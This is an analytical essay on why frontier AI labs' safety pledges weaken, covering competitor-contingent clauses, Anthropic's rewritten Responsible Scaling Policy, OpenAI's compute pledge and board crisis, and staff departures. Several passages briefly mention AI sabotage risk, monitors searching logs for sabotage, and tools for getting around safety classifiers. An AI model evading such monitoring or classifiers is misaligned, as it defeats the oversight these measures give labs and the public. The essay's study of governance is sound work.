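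Even accurate comparisons with rivals can mislead, because some harms grow with the number of users. Suppose a small rival has 5 million users and its chatbot causes 10 serious mental health crises per million, or 50 in all. A large lab has 500 million users and causes 1 per million, or 500. If the large lab relaxes its safeguards to the rival's level, it will cause 5,000 crises, and the total for both labs will rise about ninefold. The argument for matching a rival's safeguards works better for rare misuse by experts, where one unguarded model may be enough for an attacker. Williams and colleagues point out that even then, an attacker might combine two models with different strengths to do more harm than either allows alone.

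Small changes can also add up. If each lab accepts a 5 percent rise in overall risk as too small to matter, ten such decisions raise it by 63 percent. Each lab can cite the one before it, and nobody has to defend the whole increase. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the developer it cites is a useful limit, since OpenAI can't be less careful than the least careful lab. But the promise still lets OpenAI lower its safeguards most of the way to that lab's level, and other labs may then cite OpenAI.

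If the clause covered only models that already exist, it would free the labs that are behind but bind a lab that is clearly ahead, because that lab has no equally capable rival to cite. Anthropic's 2024 wording also covered a rival "on track to imminently pass" a threshold. In a close race, the leader can nearly always find a rival that fits that description, so the wording offered a way out to the lab that would lose the most from a restriction on new capabilities.

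Drafters can reduce these problems and still keep the competitor-contingent clause. The clause could require the lab to name the rival and publish its evidence, and require an outside evaluator to agree before any safeguard changes. None of the terms in the table gave anyone outside the lab a veto. The exception could also expire after 90 days, so that the lab has to make the case again once the rival has had time to improve.

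### What people do when they fall behind

Rivals' conduct often helps explain why a lab weakens a pledge, but its effect is hard to measure from real cases. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a simple race game in pairs. In each round, players chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away. Each Unsafe choice also raised a player's own risk of a setback, which mattered only if the player won or tied. The maximum risk, for a player who always chose Unsafe, was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance of ending after each further round.

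The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Players chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 60 percent as with 90 percent. Their taste for risk, which the researchers measured separately, didn't predict their choices either.

The results about rivalry come from analyses the researchers ran afterwards. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, with odds about 1.8 or 1.9 times as high in the fullest models. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant when the researchers accounted for first-round choices, and wasn't significant when they didn't.

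The paper's title emphasizes falling behind more than these numbers justify. The same model implies that players who had just chosen Unsafe were slightly more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. The design also makes it hard to separate the effect of a player's position from that of the opponent's behavior. Every player moves at one of two fixed speeds, so a player can only be behind if the opponent has chosen Unsafe more often. The apparent fear of losing may instead be a response to an opponent who has been taking risks all along.

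The stronger finding, that people copy an opponent's unsafe choice, is also more relevant to pledges, because a competitor-contingent clause gives a lab written permission to do the same. But the participants were individuals playing for small stakes, and their unsafe choices endangered only themselves. They had made no promises, and no board, regulator or public was watching. We can't tell from the experiment how much a pledge would have restrained them, or whether they would have relaxed it more readily if a clause allowed them to.

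### Pledges to slow down once the rivals were known

By 2026 the leading labs knew who their rivals were and roughly how far apart they were, so their statements on pacing are a useful contrast with OpenAI's cap.

Employees moved first, with an open letter in July 2026 that asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count of early signatures suggesting that about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google and its DeepMind lab. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, though OpenAI wrote only that the world would need to pace progress "at some point in the future".

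Amodei went further on September 12, but he separated what Anthropic would do alone from what depended on others. He committed Anthropic unconditionally to embedded evaluators, outside experts with employee-like access who check whether the company follows its own safety practices. Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress would require coordination among companies in democratic countries, some of it with government support. The last step would be to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Berkowitz reports that Amodei thought democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China.

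Musk, Altman and Hassabis backed the plan that day, though Hassabis said the details needed work. In the remarks Berkowitz quotes, none of them gave a rate or a date, or said what his own company would do if the others did nothing.

A lab that knows its position can favor rules that suit it. A slowdown for everyone lets the leader keep its lead, and Amodei wrote that coordination would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A lab further back may also welcome a slowdown that gives it time to catch up. These motives don't make the plan bad, but they mean that a lab gives up little by agreeing to it until it has to hold back alone.

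On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, which described its plans to investors who might sue if it misled them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but would pace the frontier only as part of an industry-wide effort. That matches the September essay, so calling it a retreat would be unfair. He also found that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. It had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. If he is right, Anthropic was telling investors that its business depended on the process that Amodei wanted to slow.

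The unilateral part of the pledge has held so far. Anthropic agreed in October to an independent assessment by METR, and Amodei reports that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators. METR published findings in November and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

On November 30, less than two weeks after its shares began trading, Anthropic went beyond what Mowshowitz had found in the prospectus. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), it postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its security and safety work weren't ready. It used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*,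 Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If they are three months apart, six weeks is about half the lead. The delay is better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than an early promise could be, because Anthropic accepted it knowing what its rivals were doing.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei himself recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times attributes the shorter period to competition and pressure from investors. A lab could consistently want everyone to wait 90 days but be willing to wait only 14 if it has to do so alone, so the shorter period doesn't have to mean that Anthropic's preferences have changed since September.

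The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Amodei's promise almost worthless. He compares the AI race to driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85. Häggström thinks the driver should stop. Amodei still rejects stopping as infeasible and undesirable. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely, but outsiders can't tell when a company believes that.

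The 14-day wait is easier to check. An embedded evaluator could see when training ended and which model the researchers used afterwards, though Anthropic still decides which models count as advancing the frontier. Anthropic also calls the wait an experiment, so it can end the wait without breaking a promise.

So far Anthropic probably loses little by waiting, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make them 20 percent faster, they lose about three days' work in a 14-day wait. If it would double their speed, they would lose 14 days' work in the same wait and three months' work in a 90-day wait, in a race where the leader may be no more than three months ahead.

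## Finding who can release the lab from its pledge

Anthropic can end its 14-day wait whenever it likes, because nobody else has to agree. Many safety pledges work the same way, including some that sounded much firmer. A lab that no longer wants to keep a promise doesn't need to break it if the people who can cancel it also want to drop it. Anyone relying on a pledge therefore needs to know who can cancel it and what those people will want once it becomes hard to keep.

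### When everyone who can cancel a promise wants to

In the year-by-year example, the year 5 test costs the lab 80 on the day, when the present-biased lab values the benefit at 57. Suppose that in year 0 the founder signs a contract with a business partner, enforceable in court, that requires the lab to pay the partner 38 if it skips the test. The lab would lose 23 by running the test and 38 by skipping it, so it seems the lab will run the test.

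But the partner doesn't care about the test, and he gets nothing if the lab runs it. On the day, the lab can offer him 10 to release it from the contract. The lab loses 10 instead of 23, and he gains 10 instead of nothing. Any payment below 23 leaves both of them better off. The founder can foresee this deal in year 0, so she knows the contract won't make the lab run the test.

She would do better to sign the same contract with a customer who would lose 60 if the lab skipped the test.

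| What happens in year 5 | Lab | Partner, if he holds the contract | Customer, if she holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab runs the test | −23 | 0 | 0 |
| Lab skips the test and pays 38 | −38 | 38 | −22 |
| Lab skips the test after paying 10 for release | −10 | 10 | −50 |

The customer won't release the lab for less than 60, and the lab won't pay more than 23, so the lab runs the test. Economists call an agreement like this renegotiation-proof, meaning that no group with the power to change it will later want to. We can check whether a promise is renegotiation-proof by starting from the day it falls due. We add up what everyone whose consent the lab needs would lose by agreeing to release it, then compare that total with what the lab would gain. If the lab would gain more, it can compensate them all and cancel the promise.

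The answer can change as the stakes rise. In year 6 the test costs 160, so release is worth 103 to the lab. Even if the customer could insist on the test itself and not just the 38, the lab could offer her 80 and both would gain. If skipping the test would also cause the public 200 in harm, the deal would still go ahead, because the public isn't a party to the contract.

Threats can fail for the same reason. Suppose two labs agree to develop AI carefully, which earns each of them 3 a year. If one races while the other is careful, the racer earns 4 and the other nothing. If both race, they earn 1 each. Each threatens to race forever if the other cheats. But once one has cheated, both would rather go back to earning 3, so a cheat can expect forgiveness. In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989), Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin studied which punishments survive this problem. In one that does,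 the cheat has to be careful for a year while the other lab races. The wronged lab earns 4 that year, so it doesn't want to call the punishment off, and the cheat accepts it to get back to earning 3. This remedy is unattractive for AI because it punishes one lab's racing by having the other race.

Mathias Dewatripont showed in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (1988) that a contract may also survive because one side knows less than the other. A firm might sign a labor contract that commits it to fight any new competitor. Once a competitor arrives, the firm and its workers could both gain from softening the contract, but the workers may refuse because they can't tell whether the firm needs the concession. Similarly, an outsider who can't check a lab's claim that a pledge has become pointless has good reason not to release the lab from it.

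Some renegotiation is useful because nobody can foresee everything. In *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988), Oliver Hart and John Moore considered a buyer and a seller who can't cover every situation in their contract, so they revise it when they know more. But each expects the other to use the renegotiation to take part of the return on its earlier investment, so both invest too little. Researchers and donors who expect a lab to reopen its pledge have a similar reason to give the lab less.

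### Promises a lab makes to itself

Many safety pledges have no counterparty. The lab writes a policy, publishes it and keeps the power to rewrite it. Thomas Hobbes described this position in *Leviathan* (1651), where he argued that a sovereign isn't subject to his own laws because he can repeal any that trouble him. He concluded that "he that is bound to himself only is not bound".

If you promise to drive a friend to the airport, only she can release you. If you promise yourself to go running, you are also the person the promise was made to, so you can apparently release yourself as soon as you would rather stay in bed. In *On Duties to Oneself* (1959), Marcus Singer used this point to argue that nobody can literally owe a duty to himself.

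One reply is that a promise can be real even if its maker can waive it. Daniel Muñoz argued in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself* (2020) that releasing oneself is coherent. Even if a friend would always release you from a promise, you are bound by it until you ask her. This suggests that labs have a modest duty to revise a policy openly before acting against it. Outsiders would then know that the policy had changed, though they couldn't stop the change.

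Paul Schofield replies differently in *On the Existence of Duties to the Self* (2015). He argues that people occupy different perspectives at different times, and can owe something now to the person they will be later. If you owe it to your seventy-year-old self to save, you can't simply waive that duty today on that person's behalf. This argument fits labs less well, because the later lab is the one asking for release, and a safety pledge mainly protects people outside the lab.

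People who relied on a lab's pledge may be among those who can release it. T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that if you deliberately lead someone who wants assurance to expect something of you, you normally owe it to them unless they agree otherwise. So if a lab's staff assure a recruit that it will pause when its models become too dangerous, and she takes the job for that reason, she has a claim on the lab. The lab can't release itself by amending its written pledge. It can reply that she was warned the pledge could be amended, but they then have to settle what kind of amendment she should have expected.

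### Who could have refused

A promise can protect someone other than the promisee, the person to whom it was made. If you promise a friend to look after her child, your friend can release you from the promise, but the child can't. So the questions to ask about a lab's pledge are who the promisee is, whether the lab needs their consent to be released, and what would persuade them to give it.

A promisee that can refuse may still agree to release a lab from its pledge, but it gets something in return. OpenAI needed Microsoft's signature to replace the AGI clause in their contract, and got it on terms that suited both companies. It is less clear who could release OpenAI from its profit cap. The nonprofit was the natural promisee, but it also controlled the company that wanted to raise money, so one board represented both sides. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities,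 could object from outside, and the nonprofit ended up with a stake in the company.

Anthropic needed no outsider's consent to drop its promise to pause, and it compensated nobody.

### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), of September 2023, was a set of if-then commitments. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. If a model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's assessment for GovAI, quotes Anthropic's later description of the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The policy also had an exception for emergencies, which Anthropic widened in 2024 to cover careless rivals.

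Anthropic made this commitment to the public, but nobody can refuse a change on the public's behalf. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to help keep the company to its mission. The board has to hear the Trust's opinion but doesn't need its agreement. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect but doesn't have to give advance notice.

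| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promises to pause if safeguards aren't ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Allows six months between full rounds of testing, up from three; replaces tests fixed in advance with a case argued for each model; adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Splits the AI research threshold in two; adds a weapons threshold; drops a promise to define the tests for each level one level ahead |
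| 2.2 | May 2025 | No longer requires ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the unilateral pause; adds Risk Reports and a Roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold; notes that Anthropic may still pause whenever it sees fit |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Gives the Trust powers over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
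| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrows the AI research threshold; guarantees unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

Some of the early changes relaxed a rule that Anthropic had just missed or was about to face. Anthropic (2026) admits in its changelog that in 2024 it finished one round of tests three days late. Version 2.0 then doubled the interval between tests from three months to six, which Anthropic said would leave more time to improve them. Version 2.2 relaxed the ASL-3 security standard about a week before Anthropic first had to meet it. Anthropic argued that someone seeking help with a weapon was more likely to trick a model into answering than to have an insider steal it. Both reasons are plausible, but each time Anthropic was deciding whether to grant its own request.

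The policy did change what Anthropic did. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and a model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led the work on version 3.0, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that this took work from many departments. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products, other staff had to handle complaints and requests for exemptions, and partner companies that sold the models had to run the classifiers too. He believes Anthropic wouldn't have achieved such protection without something like the RSP. So Anthropic kept a promise that no outsider could enforce when, by its own account, the burden was reasonable.

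The next levels looked far more demanding. One threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Crossing it would have required the company to make a detailed case that it had controlled the risks of misaligned models. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed this threshold but that ruling it out was becoming difficult. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0 and kept only a higher one. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

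### What replaced the pause

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. On its own, it would at least maintain its ASL-3 protections, but it moved the more demanding standards, such as security strong enough to stop governments from stealing its models, into recommendations that it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

Anthropic also promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and its more dangerous internal ones. In each report, it has to explain why it thinks the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. It sets dated goals in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap and describes them as public targets, not hard commitments. It still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its close rivals have contained the risks and it hasn't.

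Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the default. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals didn't adopt similar ones. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and tightens them if rivals do the same or if it is well ahead. Evidence about rivals is usually unclear, and in that case the new wording favors carrying on, whereas the old wording favored caution.

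Since version 3.2, the Trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report, the reviewers must have its approval, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. The Trust has also had something close to a veto since version 3.0, because both it and the board must approve the Risk Report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals' models make its own contribution to the risk small.

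These powers are useful because the Trust would be hard to buy out. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as financially disinterested, so they shouldn't profit from a faster release. But the Trust's powers over Risk Reports come from the RSP, which the board can amend after consulting the Trust, even without its consent. To make the veto renegotiation-proof, Anthropic would have to require the Trust's consent to any change that weakens the veto.

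Outside review began before the policy required it. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's first Risk Report. METR wrote a second review to match Anthropic's planned revisions to the report, but advised readers to use the first review, which assessed the report as METR originally received it.

### The argument over version 3.0

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still unclear. Second, it had expected the thresholds to prompt wider action, but governments had done less than it hoped. Third, no lab could provide some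 of the later safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

Karnofsky adds that rigid rules can lead to bad decisions. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would reach the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have the expected security ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down about as much. He thought Anthropic would be wrong to do that alone, since other labs would carry on and Anthropic would look alarmist. The prospect of such a delay also distorted the company's risk assessments, because staff knew it would follow if they found that a model had crossed a threshold.

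If he is right, the promise stopped being renegotiation-proof well before it fell due, because the people who could cancel it thought keeping it would require a very large sacrifice and do little good if Anthropic acted alone. Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic could have kept the old policy until it had to invoke the exception, and that this wouldn't obviously have been wrong. He preferred to act early, partly because staff needed to know which safety work to prioritize.

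Critics replied that Anthropic's staff had encouraged people to see the RSP as binding. One recalled more than a dozen conversations in which employees said that it tied the company to the mast. He said they told him to hold Anthropic to the RSP, as opposed to any vague assurances about not pushing the frontier. Other critics had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards, not to remove the if-then structure, and said that people had made career decisions based on it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also wrote that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on.

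Karnofsky accepted that there was probably some truth in this, but was surprised by how few critics could say who had promised what, and who had acted on it. He had always expected large changes to a new kind of policy, and he wished the first version had sounded less like a unilateral commitment. On Scanlon's account, Karnofsky's expectations matter less than what Anthropic's employees deliberately led others to expect. A recruit who had read the policy should have expected new tests and safeguards, but it is much less clear that she should have expected Anthropic to remove the pause.

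Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who had also disputed Moskovitz's account, objected when a critic quoted his earlier defense of the RSP. He said he had been answering people who said the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. He maintained that it did, and that whether Anthropic might later change the policy was a separate question. He agreed that people should now expect less from such policies, because he had always thought their success depended on governments turning them into regulation.

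The critic answered that a pause really depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea at the time, since they could rewrite the policy if they didn't. Hubinger is right that a clear trigger for pausing differs from the power to release the lab from its pledge. But anyone who wants to know whether a lab will pause needs to know about both, and the power to release the lab was decisive here.

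Karnofsky also rejected the idea that Anthropic could revise the policy at any time. He had begun pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, and it took a year. That effort acts as a penalty for revising, but probably a small one. If it counted as 10 for our imaginary lab, the lab would accept a test costing up to 67 on the day instead of 57. When the cost doubles from 40 to 80 in a year, the lab would abandon the test either way. A revision also frees the lab from every later test, which makes the effort easier to justify.

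He wants people to judge such changes on their merits, without assuming that loosening a commitment is bad. This is reasonable if a policy is mainly a way to focus a company's work, as he thinks the RSP was. But it gives outsiders little protection, because the company decides what the merits are. Another critic noted that Amodei and Karnofsky both stood to gain a fortune from Anthropic's share offering. Their reasons could still be correct, but a promisee with different interests would have made them easier to trust.

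Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but later came to see it more favorably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. If it had kept the promise and relied on the exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that it was adding little to the risk, even if that was false. They preferred an open change to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep, and they valued the Risk Reports. But they fault Anthropic for not correcting the impression that the pause was binding, and they worry that other labs will weaken their policies without being as transparent. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for its most capable models.

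Anthropic has met some of its new goals early. It had launched its ambitious security research projects by April. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October it completed an automated system for finding ways around its classifiers, almost three months ahead of schedule. Anthropic chose these goals because it thought it could achieve them, so meeting them doesn't show that they put as much pressure on the company as the threat of a pause did.

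### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

The threshold that version 3.0 kept concerns AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Under version 3.4, Anthropic meets it if its models could replace all of its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also meets it if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration likely. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplied effective computing power by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by about 81.

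Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, still put the speed-up below 2. METR, which saw the full report, calculated that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97 (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). METR thought the public version understated the acceleration and that Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned against that. On November 2, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on November 10 it told them that it had (Zinner, 2026).

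Anthropic based this finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold itself. Outsiders can't check the finding properly because Anthropic keeps some of its forecasts secret to avoid helping rivals.

The finding partly supports Karnofsky's argument about incentives. A lab that no longer has to pause can more easily admit that it has crossed a line, and Anthropic admitted this while trying to sell shares. But a company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose risks, and METR's criticism of the August report suggests that dropping the pause hadn't made Anthropic fully candid.

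At this threshold, the revised policy requires work and reporting but not a pause. Anthropic has to complete its security research projects, keep central logs of all critical AI development, and have other AI systems search them for signs of sabotage or theft. It must test its models' alignment systematically and get better at finding flaws in its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. It also has to report on its progress, subject to review by at least one disinterested expert.

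Some of these duties may not apply yet. Anthropic requires a full outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses the research threshold. If its overall progress has crossed that threshold but no single model has, Anthropic could argue that it has no "highly capable" model. It told investors it was still evaluating the implications.

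The old policy could have required much more. By Karnofsky's account, people generally understood it to require security against state-backed thieves at roughly this point, a level Anthropic could have reached only by pausing or slowing down drastically. Anthropic has since redefined the threshold twice, and the old safeguards might not have applied until a model actually crossed it. Still, Anthropic released itself from its pledge to pause less than nine months before announcing that it had reached the successor to one of the thresholds that worried Karnofsky.

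Anthropic then slowed down somewhat anyway. The Straits Times reported that it had recently paused the general release of new frontier models and put off the full internal use of one, in addition to the training delay and the 14-day wait that Amodei announced on November 30. Lotz reports that Amodei called the training delay proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. The RSP required none of these steps, so they fit Anthropic's statement in version 3.1 that it could still pause without being obliged to. They are also far smaller than the pause, possibly lasting years, that Karnofsky had feared.

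## Checking whether the people who promised still decide

Anthropic's leaders chose to delay training in November 2026, and other leaders might have chosen differently. Ulysses was the same man when he ordered his crew to keep him bound and when he begged for release, but a company's leaders can change between making a pledge and having to keep it.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife consents to revoke it, and makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of the man who asks as only his corrupted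 later self.

In middle age he does ask. Someone who was promised something can normally release the person who promised it, but she may think that the young man she promised is gone and that nobody else can release her. Parfit took this view seriously because he thought the connections between a person's earlier and later selves, such as shared aims and beliefs, come in degrees.

It is easier to measure how much of the original remains in a company than in a person. Suppose a lab has 100 staff when it makes a pledge, a fifth of its staff leave each year, and its total headcount doubles every year. After three years, about 51 of the original 100 would remain among 800 staff. The typical view inside the lab could change completely even if nobody changed their mind.

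### Whether successors are bound

Elster had earlier described a constitution as a society binding itself. In his book *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he took the view that constitutions mostly bind people other than their authors, such as political opponents and later generations. He credited the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip with the point that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. He also could not assume that the authors were wiser than the people they bound, since societies often write constitutions in times of upheaval.

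Founders who expect to share power with investors are in a similar position. A rule that restrains future shareholders barely limits the founders while they are in charge, so their support for it doesn't show that they would accept limits on themselves.

A company remains the same legal person when its leaders change, so a new chief executive has to honour a pledge that the last one made by contract. But if the pledge is a published policy that the board can amend, a new board can amend it too.

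A better moral reason for successors to keep a pledge is that people relied on it. A successor who keeps the staff and money that the pledge brought in can't easily disown it. But this reason concerns only the people who acted on the pledge, and it weakens as they leave or receive something in return.

Successors may also have consented by joining. David Hume mocked a similar argument about citizens in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), comparing them to a man carried onto a ship asleep who can leave only by jumping into the sea. A new director can leave more easily, by reading the pledge and turning down the seat. Her consent means most if the lab asks for it openly. Thomas Jefferson proposed in 1789 that laws should lapse after 19 years, because by then most of the adults alive when they passed would be dead. At the imaginary lab, half of the original staff would be gone in about three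 years, so asking the board to readopt the pledge every three years would serve the same purpose.

### How turnover weakens a pledge

A pledge often depends on a few people who understand why the company made it, and they may leave. Several of Anthropic's founders worked at OpenAI when it published its Charter. ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) recounts how they broke away with their own ideas about how to develop AI. OpenAI thereby lost some of the Charter's natural defenders to a rival.

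Hiring can have the same effect more slowly. A research group attracts people who care about its mission, while a company with a popular product also needs people who are good at selling it. New investors may want voting rights as well as a financial return.

Suppose a new chief executive takes over the lab in the year-by-year example. She has no present bias but values each test's benefit at only 30, which is 28.5 when discounted to the day of the test. She will run the year 3 test, which costs 20, and cancel the year 4 test, which costs 40. A present-biased founder would still have run the year 4 test and would have agreed to another at the same cost in the distant future, but the new chief executive would refuse both.

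A buyer can replace all of a company's decision-makers at once. The law professor Stavros Gadinis, in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers said the company was worth that refusing would have breached their duties to shareholders, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation can consider other interests, so they have grounds to refuse such an offer, but they aren't required to.

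Sometimes a seller's terms constrain the buyer. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. In 2021 the brand said it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, and seven American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money, as Fortune (2026) recounts. The law professor Jesse Fried told the magazine that the board could do whatever it wanted, however much it hurt Unilever, and that its members were hard to remove. The terms made it expensive for Unilever to get its way but didn't stop it from eventually selling the Israeli business to a local company over the board's objections.

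### OpenAI's board and its computing pledge

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors pressed for his return. He was back within days, and three of the four directors who voted against him left the board.

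Fortune describes the firing as reportedly motivated in part by safety concerns, but Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust. The firing is therefore not a clear case of a board enforcing a safety pledge, but it does show that the people with the legal power to decide may be unable to carry out their decision when the staff can walk out together.

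Four months earlier, in July 2023, OpenAI had promised a new team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over four years. The team was to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Its leaders were Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who later voted as a director to remove Altman. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had at times struggled to get computing power. A few days later, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never given it close to 20 percent. Altman conceded that OpenAI had much more to do, and the company said it would spread the work across its research groups.

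By Leike's and Kahn's accounts, OpenAI was already falling short of its pledge before the leaders left, so their departure didn't cause the shortfall. But once they and their team were gone, nobody at OpenAI had the job of asking for the rest of what had been pledged.

Growing costs explain this pledge's weakening less well than they do for most pledges, because OpenAI had promised a share of the computing power it had in 2023. If its computing power doubled every year, the promised amount would be 1.25 percent of the total by July 2027. But chips were scarce in the pledge's first year, and a lab with a successful new product could always find another use for them. Outsiders couldn't tell how much OpenAI owed in any given month, which made the pledge easy to put off.

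### What Google took over from DeepMind

Google bought the London lab DeepMind in January 2014. DeepMind's founders reportedly demanded an ethics board to oversee their technology and a ban on its military use. Neither company published the terms, and Google never said who sat on the board. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that, after years of talks, Google had rejected the founders' request for more independence. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group.

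In May 2024, about 200 employees signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts, *Time* reported that August. The following February, Google dropped its public promise not to build AI for weapons. Demis Hassabis, the DeepMind founder who had reportedly helped obtain the ban, co-wrote the announcement.

Google made its promises to the founders in 2014, but they became its employees through the sale. To enforce the conditions, they would have had to challenge their own employer, and they were also free to agree to change them. The 200 employees had no standing to do either, whatever they had understood when they joined. A seller who wants conditions to hold even if she changes her mind needs to give the right to enforce them to someone who won't work for the buyer.

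### The departures of autumn 2026

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, speaking for himself, put the chance of such an extinction within a decade above 10 percent, but he considers current models low-risk and has stayed.

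David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) says he called the company's culture "broken", and that OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

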